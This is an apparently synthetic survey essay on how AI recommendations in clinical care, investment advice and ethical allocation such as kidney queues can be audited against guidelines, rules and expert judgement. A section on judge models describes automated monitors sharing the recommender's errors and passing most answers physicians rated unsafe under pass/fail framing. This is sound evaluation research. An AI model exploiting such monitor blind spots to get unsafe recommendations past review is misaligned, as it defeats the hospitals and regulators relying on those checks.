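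The profiles raised GPT-5.5's score for planning treatment from 0.48 to 0.66. Profiles that specialists had written by hand raised it only slightly further, to 0.68, so extracting the obligations from guidelines doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. But Cao and Chen use language models both to extract a model's claims and to judge them, and they warn that an early misreading can affect every later step. They have tested the method only on lung disease.

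In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned guideline recommendations into decision trees and then into small computer programs. They discarded any recommendation that did not specify a concrete action under stated conditions, which would exclude advice such as "tailor treatment to the patient". They used the programs to train a model, whose average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 53.29% to 58.77%. The improvement supports the training method, but it doesn't show that the programs can catch a bad recommendation.

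However, an auditor could adapt a good test from Shen and colleagues, who change one fact about an imaginary patient and rerun the program to see whether the guideline's recommendation changes. The auditor could add an aspirin allergy to Nadia's record and rerun the agent. If the agent still recommended aspirin, it would fail. That result would be less ambiguous than an unchanged answer in Bolla and colleagues' experiment, because the rule determines what the agent should recommend.

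### A proposed rubric for clinical reasoning

Doctors must also judge steps that no guideline spells out, such as whether a set of symptoms makes one diagnosis more likely than another. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) covers seven areas, including factual accuracy, diagnosis, uncertainty and safety. The rubric applies only to the written reasoning, which may not reflect what happened inside the model.

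For the validity of the steps, the scores mean roughly this:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | A fundamental error or contradiction invalidates the conclusion or could lead to harmful treatment |
| 2 | Several steps lack support, and important conclusions do not follow |
| 3 | Most steps are defensible, and one or two doubtful ones do not change the main conclusion |
| 4 | The evidence supports every clinically important step, with no serious contradictions |
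| 5 | All steps have good support, and the response makes the links to the evidence explicit without overstating them |

Each step has to be defensible on the evidence available at the time. It does not have to follow with logical certainty, since medical conclusions rarely do. A response can earn full credit even if its reasoning differs from what the raters expected. "Nadia has high blood pressure, so aspirin is worth discussing" would be a reasonable step. "She has high blood pressure, so she will get pre-eclampsia without aspirin" would be unreasonable because it treats a risk as a certainty.

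When an otherwise excellent answer overlooks an allergy, the rubric reflects the error better than a total score would, because raters record critical safety errors separately and good marks elsewhere cannot cancel them. A model that fails to ask for essential information can score at most 2 out of 5 for information-seeking, however many other useful questions it asks.

Nobody has validated the rubric yet. Jiang and colleagues say they have not tested whether raters agree, whether the scores measure clinical reasoning, or whether the scores are useful in practice. The rubric also requires clinicians to review criteria for each case in advance, which is feasible for a fixed set of test cases but hardly feasible for thousands of new prescriptions a day.

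### Judge models that share the recommender's errors

A hospital could have a second model rate the recommendations, but two models trained on similar text may make the same errors. Suppose an agent makes 10 wrong recommendations in 100. A judge model whose errors were independent of the agent's would catch 80% of them, leaving 2. If the judge makes the same error as the agent in 5 of the 10 and catches 80% of the other 5, 6 remain.

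Buckley and colleagues found no systematic tendency for GPT-5, Claude or Gemini to favour its own answers. This is reassuring about bias, but the models can still make the same mistakes. Their scores also differed considerably, with averages for the same answers up to 17 percentage points apart on one set of cases. On management cases, Claude agreed with physicians' scores 84% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 95% of the time.

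Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores. On three of five tasks, its agreement with physicians matched or exceeded their agreement with each other. A model trained this way can also learn physicians' faults, and the researchers suggest that one generous score may reflect the leniency of the physician whose grading it learned.

A judge model's agreement with physicians can also depend on how it is asked to rate safety. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an evaluation of decision support for children's care. Judge models agreed with physicians when rating safety on a scale, but when they had to choose between pass and fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. A hospital that tested its judge on the scale and then used it to pass or block recommendations could badly overestimate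 how well it blocks unsafe ones.

Narrow questions should reduce the problem of shared errors. A judge can compare a claim with a quotation without relying on its own information about the right dose of aspirin, so an error in that information should do less harm than if the judge were asked whether the treatment was correct.

### How often doctors agree on management

Any check that uses doctors' choices as its standard is limited by how often doctors agree. *Widely Available Large Language Models Are Not a Reliable Source* asked three shoulder specialists and three residents how to treat 40 fictional patients after a first shoulder dislocation. All three specialists chose the same treatment in 32.5% of cases, and all six doctors did so in 15.0%. In *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, all three experts agreed on the direction of treatment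 in 17 of 40 scenarios, and two of the three agreed in the rest.

*Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* reports much higher agreement, with an independent specialist matching a hospital's tumour board on radiotherapy in about 90% of 101 cases. This figure is not directly comparable with the rate of unanimity among three doctors, because unanimity is harder to reach than agreement between one doctor and a board. If three doctors each have an independent 70% chance of choosing the most popular treatment, all three will choose it only 34% of the time.

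How far a recommendation can be checked against guidelines may also depend on the severity of the illness. In *Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models in cervical dysplasia*, certified specialists answered multiple-choice questions about managing abnormal cells of the cervix. On average, their answers matched those of the guideline's authors 69.57% of the time, with 80% agreement for the most severe precancerous changes and 46.67% for the mildest. The specialists disagreed with one another in 19 of the 23 cases.

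Some of this disagreement is probably due to specialists' errors. The researchers kept only cases on which the guideline's authors agreed, so a specialist who chose differently may not have known the recommendation. In other cases, two treatments may be equally defensible, so a system that always chose a defensible one would still often differ from a particular doctor. A system that agrees with one doctor 70% of the time could therefore be excellent or make serious mistakes. A fairer test would have several doctors list every acceptable treatment, and the unsafe ones, before anyone sees the system's answer.

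Doctors also disagree when they grade AI answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Adding context and clarifying wording should therefore help, but probably not much, because these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

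A second doctor would also be an imperfect check on an automated auditor. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts. The specialists showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which specialist's judgments the researchers treated as correct.

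### Silent, outdated and conflicting guidelines

Sometimes no rule covers the patient's condition. If Nadia had a rare blood disorder that the guideline's panel never considered, a search would still find the passage on aspirin and quote it exactly. But her doctor would have to reason from how the disorder affects bleeding, or from a few published cases. A check could at least show that no rule covers her disorder, so that the doctor doesn't mistake a quotation about other women for evidence about Nadia.

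Guidelines also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues included a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease alongside guidelines on blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes from 2025 and 2026. A model's quotation from the 2019 guideline could be accurate even though a newer guideline had replaced the advice. Software can select the latest version. Shen and colleagues do this when two guidelines cover the same disease and population, and they use only American sources because recommendations vary between countries. Even the latest guideline can be out of date if an important trial has appeared since.

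Conflicts between guidelines are harder to resolve. Suppose Nadia had a bleeding stomach ulcer last year. One guideline recommends discussing aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, and another advises people with her history to avoid it. VerClin would drop the first recommendation if its exclusions mentioned ulcers, or if every specialist model that reviewed it classified it as not applicable to Nadia. Otherwise it could pass both recommendations to GPT-5.2, with the higher-priority one first. The order would draw attention to the more serious danger, but it wouldn't show whether a 3-in-100 reduction in the risk of pre-eclampsia is worth the extra risk of bleeding.

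Guideline panels can write exclusions for common combinations of conditions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A patient with 5 conditions has 10 pairs that might interact, and a patient with 10 conditions has 45. The advice for a pair may also depend on how severe each condition is. Older patients with several diseases often need the most medicines, so a check that works only for one disease at a time will be least reliable for some of the people who most need it.

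### Justified departures from a guideline

A doctor is justified in departing from a guideline when something about the patient removes or outweighs the reason for the rule. Aspirin is recommended because it usually prevents more harm than it causes, but a recent bleeding ulcer may make this untrue for Nadia. Her considered refusal would be a different kind of reason not to prescribe it, and respecting it would not depart from the guideline, which only calls for doctors to discuss aspirin.

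Cao and Chen allow for exceptions by treating obligations as defaults, which they apply in light of the patient's history and other illnesses. It is hard to allow good exceptions without accepting every excuse. A hospital could require an agent that departs from a guideline to name the rule, state the fact that makes Nadia different and explain how that fact affects the reason for the rule. Software could confirm that her chart records an ulcer, but a doctor would usually have to judge whether the ulcer was serious enough to justify the exception.

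The hospital could also look for patterns in an agent's recommendations. If the agent advised 30% of pregnant women with high blood pressure against aspirin because of bleeding, but only 5% of them had a history of bleeding, reviewers would have good reason to read those charts. They should also be suspicious if the agent never departed from the guideline, because some of those women will have had ulcers.

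## How far financial recommendations can be checked for suitability

Regulators specify what a financial adviser must find out about a client, but leave the adviser to decide which investments fit. Finance has no close equivalent of a clinical guideline. No expert panel publishes a rule that a 40-year-old with two children should hold 60% of her savings in shares. Software can therefore check a recommendation against the facts about the client, but usually not against an agreed right answer.

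### What the rules require

FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokerages, requires a broker to have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation suits the customer (*2111. Suitability*). The broker must make reasonable efforts to learn the customer's investment profile, which includes her age, other investments, finances, tax status, aims, experience, risk tolerance, time horizon and liquidity needs (how soon she may have to turn the investment into cash).

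FINRA explains that the rule covers advice to hold an investment as well as advice to buy or sell one. An agent that advised the house buyer to keep his shares until his deposit was due would need as good a reason as one that advised him to buy them.

FINRA does not apply its suitability rule to recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest, a stricter Securities and Exchange Commission rule for brokers' recommendations to ordinary customers. Under that regulation, a broker must act in the customer's best interest when making a recommendation and must not put the broker's own interests first. Suppose two funds hold the same shares and both suit a client, but one charges more and pays the broker a commission. Recommending the more expensive fund might pass a suitability test, but it would be hard to defend as in the client's best interest.

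The European Union's main law on investment services, MiFID II, requires firms to ask about a client's knowledge, experience, aims, risk tolerance and finances, including her ability to bear losses. Without this information, a firm must not make a recommendation. Using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility. The firm must also explain to an ordinary client in writing how its advice suits her. This explanation is closer to a justification than the reasons American lenders must give applicants they refuse. The United Kingdom kept similar rules after it left the EU.

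All these duties apply only if there is a recommendation or advice. FINRA does not define "recommendation" and says that whether something counts as one depends on the facts and circumstances. The house buyer had told his agent to buy whenever the price dropped, so the brokerage could argue that it only carried out his instruction. If a regulator agreed, the suitability rules would not protect him, even though the purchase would be just as bad for him.

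The European wording distinguishes a client's willingness to bear risk from her capacity to bear it, which people often confuse. Willingness is how much uncertainty she is prepared to accept in the hope of a higher return. Capacity is how much she could lose without having to give up something important. The house buyer may be very willing to take risks, but he has almost no capacity to lose his deposit. A well-paid 30-year-old with large savings may have plenty of capacity and still hate to see her account fall. An adviser needs to know both to tell whether an investment suits the client.

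### Auditing the order itself

The easiest part to check is whether the proposed trade makes sense as an order. Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, argue that this check should come before any judgement about returns. They give an AI adviser the same case several times and measure three things:

- Validity is the share of runs in which the recommendation breaks none of the stated constraints.
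- Stability is how far the recommendations overlap from one run to the next.
- Agreement is how far they overlap with the choices of a fixed reference policy.

Suppose the adviser picks companies X and Y in the first run and X and Z in the second. One of the three companies appears in both lists, so stability is 1/3. If the reference policy picks X and Y, agreement is 100% in the first run and 50% in the second, or 75% on average. Whether the client could afford the shares is a matter of validity, which neither number measures.

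The constraints include spending no more cash than the client has, buying only permitted shares, citing only facts that appear in the case, and not splitting an order in a way that raises the fee. Suppose a client has $900 to invest, and her broker charges $2.50 for every $1,000 of an order or part of it:

fee = $2.50 × (order ÷ $1,000, rounded up)

Each order carries a $2.50 fee. The software rejects two $450 orders in different companies because they would cost $5.00 in fees, while a single $900 order would cost $2.50. Each $450 order is large enough on its own, since the minimum is $250, the size at which the fee is 1% of the order.

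Even this rule contains a judgement about what is good for the client. The second fee is about 0.3% of $900. If she owned no other investments, she might reasonably pay that to avoid putting everything into one company. Barbieri and colleagues say that the fee comparison is not advice to buy only one asset, but they still count every split that raises the fee as a violation in their audit.

To show that a program can do well on one of the three measures and badly on another, they wrote five simple programs and ran each five times on 120 cases. All but the first had a deliberate fault.

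| Program | Validity | Agreement | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the constraints | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Splits orders | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Keeps changing its picks | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Cites unsupported facts | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Overspends | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The program that ranked first for agreement with the reference policy broke a constraint in 42% of its runs. The researchers built such faults into the programs, so the table does not show how often real AI advisers have them.

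Barbieri and colleagues also tested two leading models on 24 cases designed to be difficult, running each case three times. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5's answers were valid in 60% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8's in 53%. Stating the rules in words made little difference, giving 58% and 57%. When they supplied the results of the fee arithmetic, validity rose to 100% and 99%.

They conclude that the models failed mainly at computation rather than judgement. This fits GPT-5.5 well, whose invalid runs all involved splits that raised fees or orders below the minimum, but Opus 4.8 more often gave no amounts at all (30 of its 72 runs with the plain prompt). The test's design also favoured this conclusion, because almost every constraint was a sum or a lookup, so a mistake about what the client needed would not have counted as a failure. A brokerage should still leave the arithmetic to ordinary software.

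### When the $900 is next month's rent

Suppose the client needs her $900 for rent next month. The single order still passes the audit because she has the cash, the share is on the permitted list and she pays only one fee. The adviser might also give the same answer every time and agree perfectly with the reference policy.

The order is still unsuitable. A 10% fall in the share price would leave her more than $90 short of her rent, while a 10% rise would gain her less than $90 after fees, which is worth far less to her than keeping her home. An investor with $50,000 in the bank could make the same trade without risking their rent.

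The design of Barbieri and colleagues allows a brokerage to add constraints, and one for this case would be simple:

money available to invest = cash − money needed soon

The answer is $900 − $900 = $0 for this client and $60,000 − $60,000 = $0 for the house buyer. The software could do either subtraction, but only if somebody had entered the second number. A brokerage with access to her bank account might infer her rent from a payment on the first of every month, but it would still have to ask the house buyer about his flat.

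Software checks suitability better when the relevant facts are already in the account. In one test case, buying shares in the company with the highest quality score would have raised the client's exposure to a single theme from 23.0% to 30.7%, well above the 20% limit. The audit ranked a lower-scoring industrial company above it, which would have spread her money more widely. This does check whether an investment suits a particular client, although it would miss shares she held with another broker.

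### Advice that follows one answer

An agent can have a client's whole profile and still use little of it. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles. They varied age, income, savings, debt, risk tolerance, time horizon and other facts almost independently to separate the effect of each. The models divided each client's money among 20 products, such as savings accounts, bonds and growth stocks.

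Ross and Lo then fitted a simpler statistical model to predict the recommendations from the profiles, and measured how much each fact contributed to its predictions. For the proportion of money in shares, the client's stated risk tolerance contributed 88.2% with GPT-4o, 68.9% with GPT-5.4 Nano, 55.3% with GPT-5.4 and 53.5% with GPT-5.4 Mini. They call this heuristic collapse, because a decision that should depend on many facts depends mostly on one.

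The measure of collapse is the sum of the squares of each fact's contribution, which would be 1 if a single fact made the entire contribution. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for shares, and risk tolerance alone accounts for nearly all of that (0.882² ≈ 0.78). Requiring the models to search the web did not solve the problem. It reduced the contribution of risk tolerance for three models but raised it for GPT-5.4 Mini, from 53.5% to 62.5%. It also made the three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients.

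Ross and Lo conclude that the models focus almost entirely on willingness, and neglect capacity. That conclusion fits GPT-4o better than GPT-5.4, which relied most on the client's liquid assets when setting the amount to keep in cash and savings. The shortest time horizon in the profiles was one to five years, so the study did not test what the models would recommend to someone who needed the money in three months. The models might give time horizon little weight for most clients but still advise the house buyer against shares if told about the flat.

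Human advisers do not set a high standard for suitability. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) describes Canadian research in which advisers' own characteristics explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' risk tolerance, age or time horizon did. A portfolio recommended by an AI system may instead reflect a single answer on a form.

### The same client asked twice

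People often answer differently when they are asked the same question about risk again. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used an American survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. They chose from four answers, ranging from substantial risks to none, and 41% changed their answer.

Bakshi and colleagues took 800 of these households and asked seven AI models what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in shares. They changed only the answer about risk. The average change in the recommended percentage was 10.5 points for the steadiest model and 16.3 for the least steady. Counting only the households whose answer had changed, the averages ranged from 24 to 35 points. Asking a model the same question twice moved its advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models' answers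 explains little of the difference.

Some people had good reason to change their answers, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys. But Bakshi and colleagues found similar movements in a European study that asked people again after six months, with no crisis in between. Advice was least stable for clients under 40, for whom it moved by an average of 20.4 points, compared with 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over.

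Advice should respond to what a client says about risk, so the difficulty is to decide how strongly. Bakshi and colleagues use a standard method from the theory of psychological tests. It starts from the attitude that the client's other facts would predict, and moves only part of the way towards her answer:

estimated attitude = prediction + λ × (answer − prediction)

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

ρ is the reliability of the answer, estimated from how well the two surveys match, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts predict. In the American survey, ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ was about 0.33. If a client's answer moved one step, the estimate of her attitude should move about a third of a step. By this standard, the models reacted 2.4 to 3.3 times too strongly.

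That figure depends on several assumptions. One is that when a model is told the answer is very reliable, its advice shows its normal view of how attitude should affect a portfolio. If the true reliability were 0.8, six of the models would still react 1.3 to 1.5 times too strongly, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be roughly in line with the standard. The finding that advice moved by 10 to 16 points does not depend on any of these assumptions.

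When Bakshi and colleagues warned the models that clients' answers about risk are unreliable, most of the models gave steadier advice. But for clients who said they would take no financial risk, the average recommended allocation to shares rose from 4% to 22%. This made the advice worse for any of these clients who meant what they said, and the models had no information that could identify them.

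It worked much better to ask the client about the change. In a further test, the adviser did this when her new answer differed by one step from her previous one. If she said she had picked the wrong answer, the unwanted movement in advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and if she said the change was deliberate, the advice still followed it. This is a best case because the researchers wrote both the question and the replies, and a real client may not be sure which answer she meant. Still, a brokerage could easily add such a question before changing a client's investments.

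### A lifetime plan as the standard

The life-cycle model gives economists a fuller standard of good advice. It calculates how much a person should spend, save and invest each year when her future income and investment returns are uncertain. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a simulated person starts work at 22, retires at 65 and lives to 90 at most. She may lose her job, get a better one or lose money on her investments.

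The model looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

Σ βᵗ × u(cₜ), where u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

In this formula, cₜ is what she spends in year t, and u is the benefit she gets from spending it. A computer can solve the problem by working backwards. It finds the best choice in the last year of life for every level of wealth, then the best choice in the year before, given what would follow, and so on back to age 22.

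The letter γ stands for her aversion to risk. Suppose she has an even chance of living on $40,000 or $60,000 a year. She would find a guaranteed $48,000 just as good if γ is 2, or a guaranteed $45,500 if γ is 5. The letter β stands for her patience. If β is 0.96, she values a benefit next year 4% less than the same benefit now.

Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for financial advice, as they would to a chatbot. They then simulated the outcomes for people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year. The advice broadly fitted the theory. Almost everyone would own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and would keep a smaller proportion of their investments in shares after about age 45. Almost everyone would have over $10,000 saved by age 30, whereas more than a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less than that.

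The details of the advice fitted less well. After losing a job, the simulated people cut their spending by roughly half, about as much as their income fell, although they had savings they could have used. In retirement, over 98% of the recommended withdrawals were at most 4% of the person's assets, which matches a popular rule of thumb. The advice also tended to let portfolios drift with the market instead of restoring the intended balance.

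The researchers then found the preferences that brought the model's plan closest to GPT-5.2's advice. These were a γ of 5.3, which is within the usual range, and a β of 1.034. A β above 1 means that the client cares more about spending next year than this year. Few clients would say that they value a benefit 30 years from now about 2.7 times as much as the same benefit today, which is what a β of 1.034 implies.

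This doesn't prove that the advice was bad. Saving so much could make sense for someone who wants to leave money to her children. The model did not include this motive, though few respondents mentioned it. GPT-5.2's high target might also help offset people's tendency to save less than they plan to. The advice after a job loss is harder to defend, since one purpose of savings is to cover bills when income stops.

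What people wrote was part of the problem. They described their finances in 43 words on average, and only 34% gave a dollar amount. With a structured prompt that gave complete financial details and mentioned life-cycle planning, spending fell less after a job loss and the estimate of β dropped to 0.99, but portfolios still drifted.

A life-cycle model can therefore show that a client's plan is inconsistent with her stated preferences, but it can't supply those preferences. Choukhmane and colleagues first compare the advice with broad principles, because precise recommendations depend on numbers such as β and γ. The model also leaves out buying a home, so an adviser using it to check the house buyer's purchase would have to add the most important fact, his deposit, by hand.

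### Which parts software can compute

Most parts of suitability combine a calculation with a fact or preference that somebody has to supply:

| Part of suitability | What software can compute | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and size of the order | Fees, cash left and limits | The fee schedule and sensible limits |
| Concentration | The share of her money in each company or sector | Investments held elsewhere |
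| Liquidity | Cash left after known spending | Plans such as buying a flat |
| Capacity for loss | Whether she could still pay her bills after a 30% fall | How secure her job is, and which spending she could give up |
| Willingness | Whether her answers conflict or have changed | Her considered view |
| Aims | The chance that a plan will reach a target | Which target matters most to her |

No adviser can ask a client about everything, but software could help choose the questions. Before a large order, it could replace each missing fact with a plausible unfavorable value and rerun the checks. If assuming that the client needs the money within a year would turn an approval into a refusal, the agent should ask about that before buying anything. It can skip a question about the client's education if no plausible answer would change the result.

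Cautious general advice can also make up for some facts that a client leaves out. Only 6% of the people in Choukhmane and colleagues' survey mentioned needing ready cash, but 84% of GPT-5.2's answers included the subject, often by suggesting an emergency fund. A client who followed that suggestion might keep her rent money out of the stock market even if she never mentioned her rent. A trading agent that only buys when the price drops does not provide this protection.

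Sometimes a client gives a wrong answer. If the agent had asked the house buyer whether he would need the $60,000 soon, and he had said no to keep the flat a secret, the brokerage might well have had a reasonable basis for recommending the shares, even though buying them would still have been wrong for him. A regulator can fairly judge the brokerage by what it knew and what it should have asked, which is a lower standard than requiring the recommendation to suit the client's actual circumstances.

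### Why later returns cannot settle the matter

Seeing whether the client makes money is a poor substitute for these checks, because returns are a very noisy measure even of skill at choosing investments. Barbieri and colleagues compared two ways of dividing money among the same 17 investments from January 2021 to June 2026. Investing equal amounts returned 22.8% a year, and using their reference policy's weights returned 20.7%. Even with more than five years of daily prices, the difference was not statistically significant after they allowed for risk and chance.

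Small differences in performance take far longer to detect than large ones. Suppose one adviser's portfolios beat another's by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 10 points. The average gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 100 years, because (2 × 10 ÷ 2)² = 100. Studying thousands of clients helps less than it would if their returns were independent, because most own similar shares and gain or lose in the same years.

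Even a perfect measure of skill would leave out the client's circumstances. A lucky gain would not justify risking a tenant's rent or a house buyer's deposit. Similarly, if a young saver puts retirement money into a diversified fund and it falls by 20% in the first year, the advice may still have been good. Regulation Best Interest judges a recommendation as of the time the broker makes it, rather than by its outcome.

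Clients' later actions can reveal more about whether advice was suitable than their returns do. Suppose a brokerage finds that 200 of the 1,000 customers who followed an agent's advice sold within three months to pay a bill they knew about when they invested. Even if some of them made a profit, the brokerage would have good evidence that the agent was not checking when customers would need their money.

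## Whether ethical judgement can be part of the check

Software can check an order's fees or a patient's allergies because people agree on what counts as a correct answer. But people can agree on all such facts and still disagree about what a hospital ought to do. This disagreement is clearest when patients compete for something scarce, as Tom did when an automated system placed him low in a queue for a kidney.

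### One kidney and two patients

Suppose one kidney is available and would suit either Tom, who is 28, or Ruth, who is 58. Their doctors agree that a transplant would give Tom 14 more years of life and Ruth 6. Tom has waited one year and Ruth five.

Expected benefit favours Tom, because the kidney would add eight more years to his life than to Ruth's. A fair procedure could favour Ruth, if the hospital has announced that whoever has waited longest comes first. Equal treatment is harder to apply. At the least, it rules out giving either patient priority because of race or religion, even if data on race would make the survival forecasts slightly more accurate. On a stronger reading, Tom and Ruth have the same claim to live, however many years each would gain, so the hospital should toss a coin.

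Institutions usually combine such considerations. Babic and colleagues mention the United Network for Organ Sharing, which administers the American transplant network and tries to balance competing moral considerations. A very simple way to do this would be to give each patient a score:

score = w × years gained + (1 − w) × years waited

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much benefit counts compared with waiting. Tom's score is 1 + 13w and Ruth's is 5 + w, so Tom comes first if w is above 1/3 and Ruth comes first if it is below. The doctors could make their forecasts more accurate, but no test on either patient would reveal the right value of w.

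### A lottery with a racially unequal result

A fair lottery could have put all 50 white patients ahead of Tom and the other black patients in the queue of 100. But this would happen only about once in 10²⁹ draws, so anyone who saw the result should suspect a fault or fraud.

In a small queue, the same pattern is quite possible. With five white and five black patients, a fair lottery would put all the white patients first about once in 252 draws. A hospital that held a draw every week would see this roughly once every five years.

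If only the procedure matters, nothing is wrong with the result, since every patient had the same chance of every place. If the distribution matters too, the hospital has some reason to object, especially if black patients in the area already find it harder to get transplants. The hospital could prevent the problem by drawing from the two groups alternately. However, race would then affect who gets a kidney, which some supporters of equal treatment want to rule out.

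Redrawing after seeing the result would be worse because it would take a place from someone who had won it under the rules, unless the hospital had announced beforehand that it might redraw. No version of the lottery takes account of how much each patient would benefit. In the queue of 100, where the black patients are younger and healthier, a random draw would probably lose years of life even if the races were perfectly mixed.

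### The argument against automating justifications

Babic and colleagues argue that people generally should not leave justifications to a machine. A model can use medical records to learn how long transplanted kidneys last, and surveys to learn what the public thinks about age limits. But neither kind of fact determines which principle a hospital should adopt.

Babic and colleagues argue that nobody has a "moral microscope" for observing objective moral truths, though many philosophers believe such truths exist. In practice, researchers tend to rely on what most people believe instead. The Moral Machine project asked participants whom a self-driving car should save, and drew moral conclusions from the most common choices. Babic and colleagues object that a majority can be wrong, since slavery in America would have been wrong even if everyone had supported it.

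They favour reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls made popular, over relying on polls alone. People compare their moral principles with their judgements about particular cases, and revise one or the other until the two fit together. Surveys can supply some of the judgements, but the result also has to cohere with moral theory.

For example, a transplant committee might start with the principle that each kidney should go where it will add the most years of life, then notice that this would often put rich patients first, because they tend to live longer. If this seems clearly unfair, the committee can amend the principle. At other times a judgement has to change. A member who wants smokers to come last may find that his reason would apply equally to people who injure themselves skiing. He may then decide that he doesn't really believe it, whereas a poll would have counted his original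 opinion.

Two careful committees could still start from different judgements and settle on different values of w. People face the same gap between facts and values as machines do, and they have no instrument for observing moral facts either. The argument therefore shows that a model cannot derive the right principle from its training data, but not that its moral arguments must be worse than a person's. A better reason to leave the choice to people may be that patients can question a committee and its members can answer for the rule they chose. Babic and colleagues describe their scepticism as a first pass and leave open whether machines might do better in future.

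### Choosing principles, applying them and noticing conflicts

Savulescu also co-wrote the proposal for Justifiable AI, in which a second model writes arguments for the first model's recommendation. Its defenders would train the second model on moral philosophy as well as medicine. The proposal is compatible with the argument against automation if people treat the model's arguments as drafts. The model could write an argument that Tom should come first because he has more years to gain, and a committee could test that argument against other cases and reject it.

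Using such a model to defend individual rankings is riskier. If the system puts Tom first, the model can cite the years he would gain, and if it puts Ruth first, the years she has waited. Both arguments sound reasonable, even though nobody has chosen a value for w. Sam's bank had a similar problem with its two cut-offs for credit scores. A hospital can avoid this by publishing its rule first and using software to check every ranking against it.

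Someone has to do three separate things to reach an ethically defensible ranking, and the argument against automation does not apply equally to all of them:

| Task | In the kidney queue | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing principles | Setting w | Yes |
| Applying them | Calculating the scores and ranking the patients | Only where applying the principle requires a further moral judgement |
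| Detecting conflicts | Noticing that benefit favours Tom and waiting favours Ruth | Hardly, if a person then resolves the conflict |

Applying a principle can require judgement as well as calculation. A rule against using race could also exclude a patient's postcode, if the postcode carries much the same information. Someone has to decide whether it does, and whether it also carries information the hospital may legitimately use.

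Babic and colleagues allow machines some role in weighing considerations. The philosopher Robbins objects that people who already know which considerations are acceptable have no need for machine learning. Babic and colleagues reply that a law school could agree to consider only grades and test scores without knowing which combination would identify the most talented students. A model could find that combination, but only because the school has already chosen its goal. A model could not find w this way, because years gained and years waited are not two signs of the same thing.

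### How consistently models resolve clinical dilemmas

Doctors often discuss such conflicts using four principles: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), acting in the patient's interest (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and treating people fairly (justice). The framework does not rank them.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, used 50 fictional dilemmas to study how models and doctors rank their priorities in practice. Each dilemma offers two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or discharging him. The researchers asked 12 language models about each case ten times, and 25 American physicians once.

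The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of their votes. But when given the same case repeatedly, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians.

To estimate each decision-maker's priorities, Chandak and colleagues labelled every option as promoting a principle (+1), violating it (−1) or neither (0). They then looked for the four weights that best fitted the choices:

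log-odds of choosing option 1 = sum of (weight × difference between the options) over the four principles

Suppose holding the patient promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, and discharging him does the reverse. The difference between the two options is 2 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy. A doctor whose weights are 0.2 for beneficence and 0.5 for autonomy would have log-odds of 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, or a 35% chance of choosing to hold him. The researchers inferred the weights from choices and rescaled them to add up to 100%.

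As a group, the physicians gave autonomy 43.7% of the weight. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave it between 6.1% and 12.8%. The other eight were within the range of individual physicians. These percentages depend heavily on how the options were labelled. When other physicians relabelled them, only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top priority, although GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 remained among the furthest from the physicians.

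The relabelling also shows that detecting a conflict takes some judgement. Pairs of physicians agreed only 59% of the time on whether an option promoted a principle, violated it or did neither. Most of their disagreements were about whether the principle was at stake. The models did fairly well at this task. On average, their written answers mentioned 86% of the principles on each side of a dilemma before recommending an option.

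The same consistency can be good or bad depending on the decision. In a kidney queue, equal treatment requires the same answer for patients with the same facts. But if doctors are evenly divided over whether a cancer patient should have palliative care, a hospital that relies on one model will give every such patient the same recommendation. Chandak and colleagues worry that these patients would lose the different perspectives they might have got from a second opinion. That is a real loss, but asking patients what they want would match them to suitable treatments better than assigning them a doctor by chance.

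### Agreement with other models and with doctors

Consulting several models can provide a second opinion. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 60 yes-or-no dilemmas, each about 18 words long, and asked each question three times. Each model gave the same answer all three times in 85% to 100% of cases. Two different models agreed 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55.

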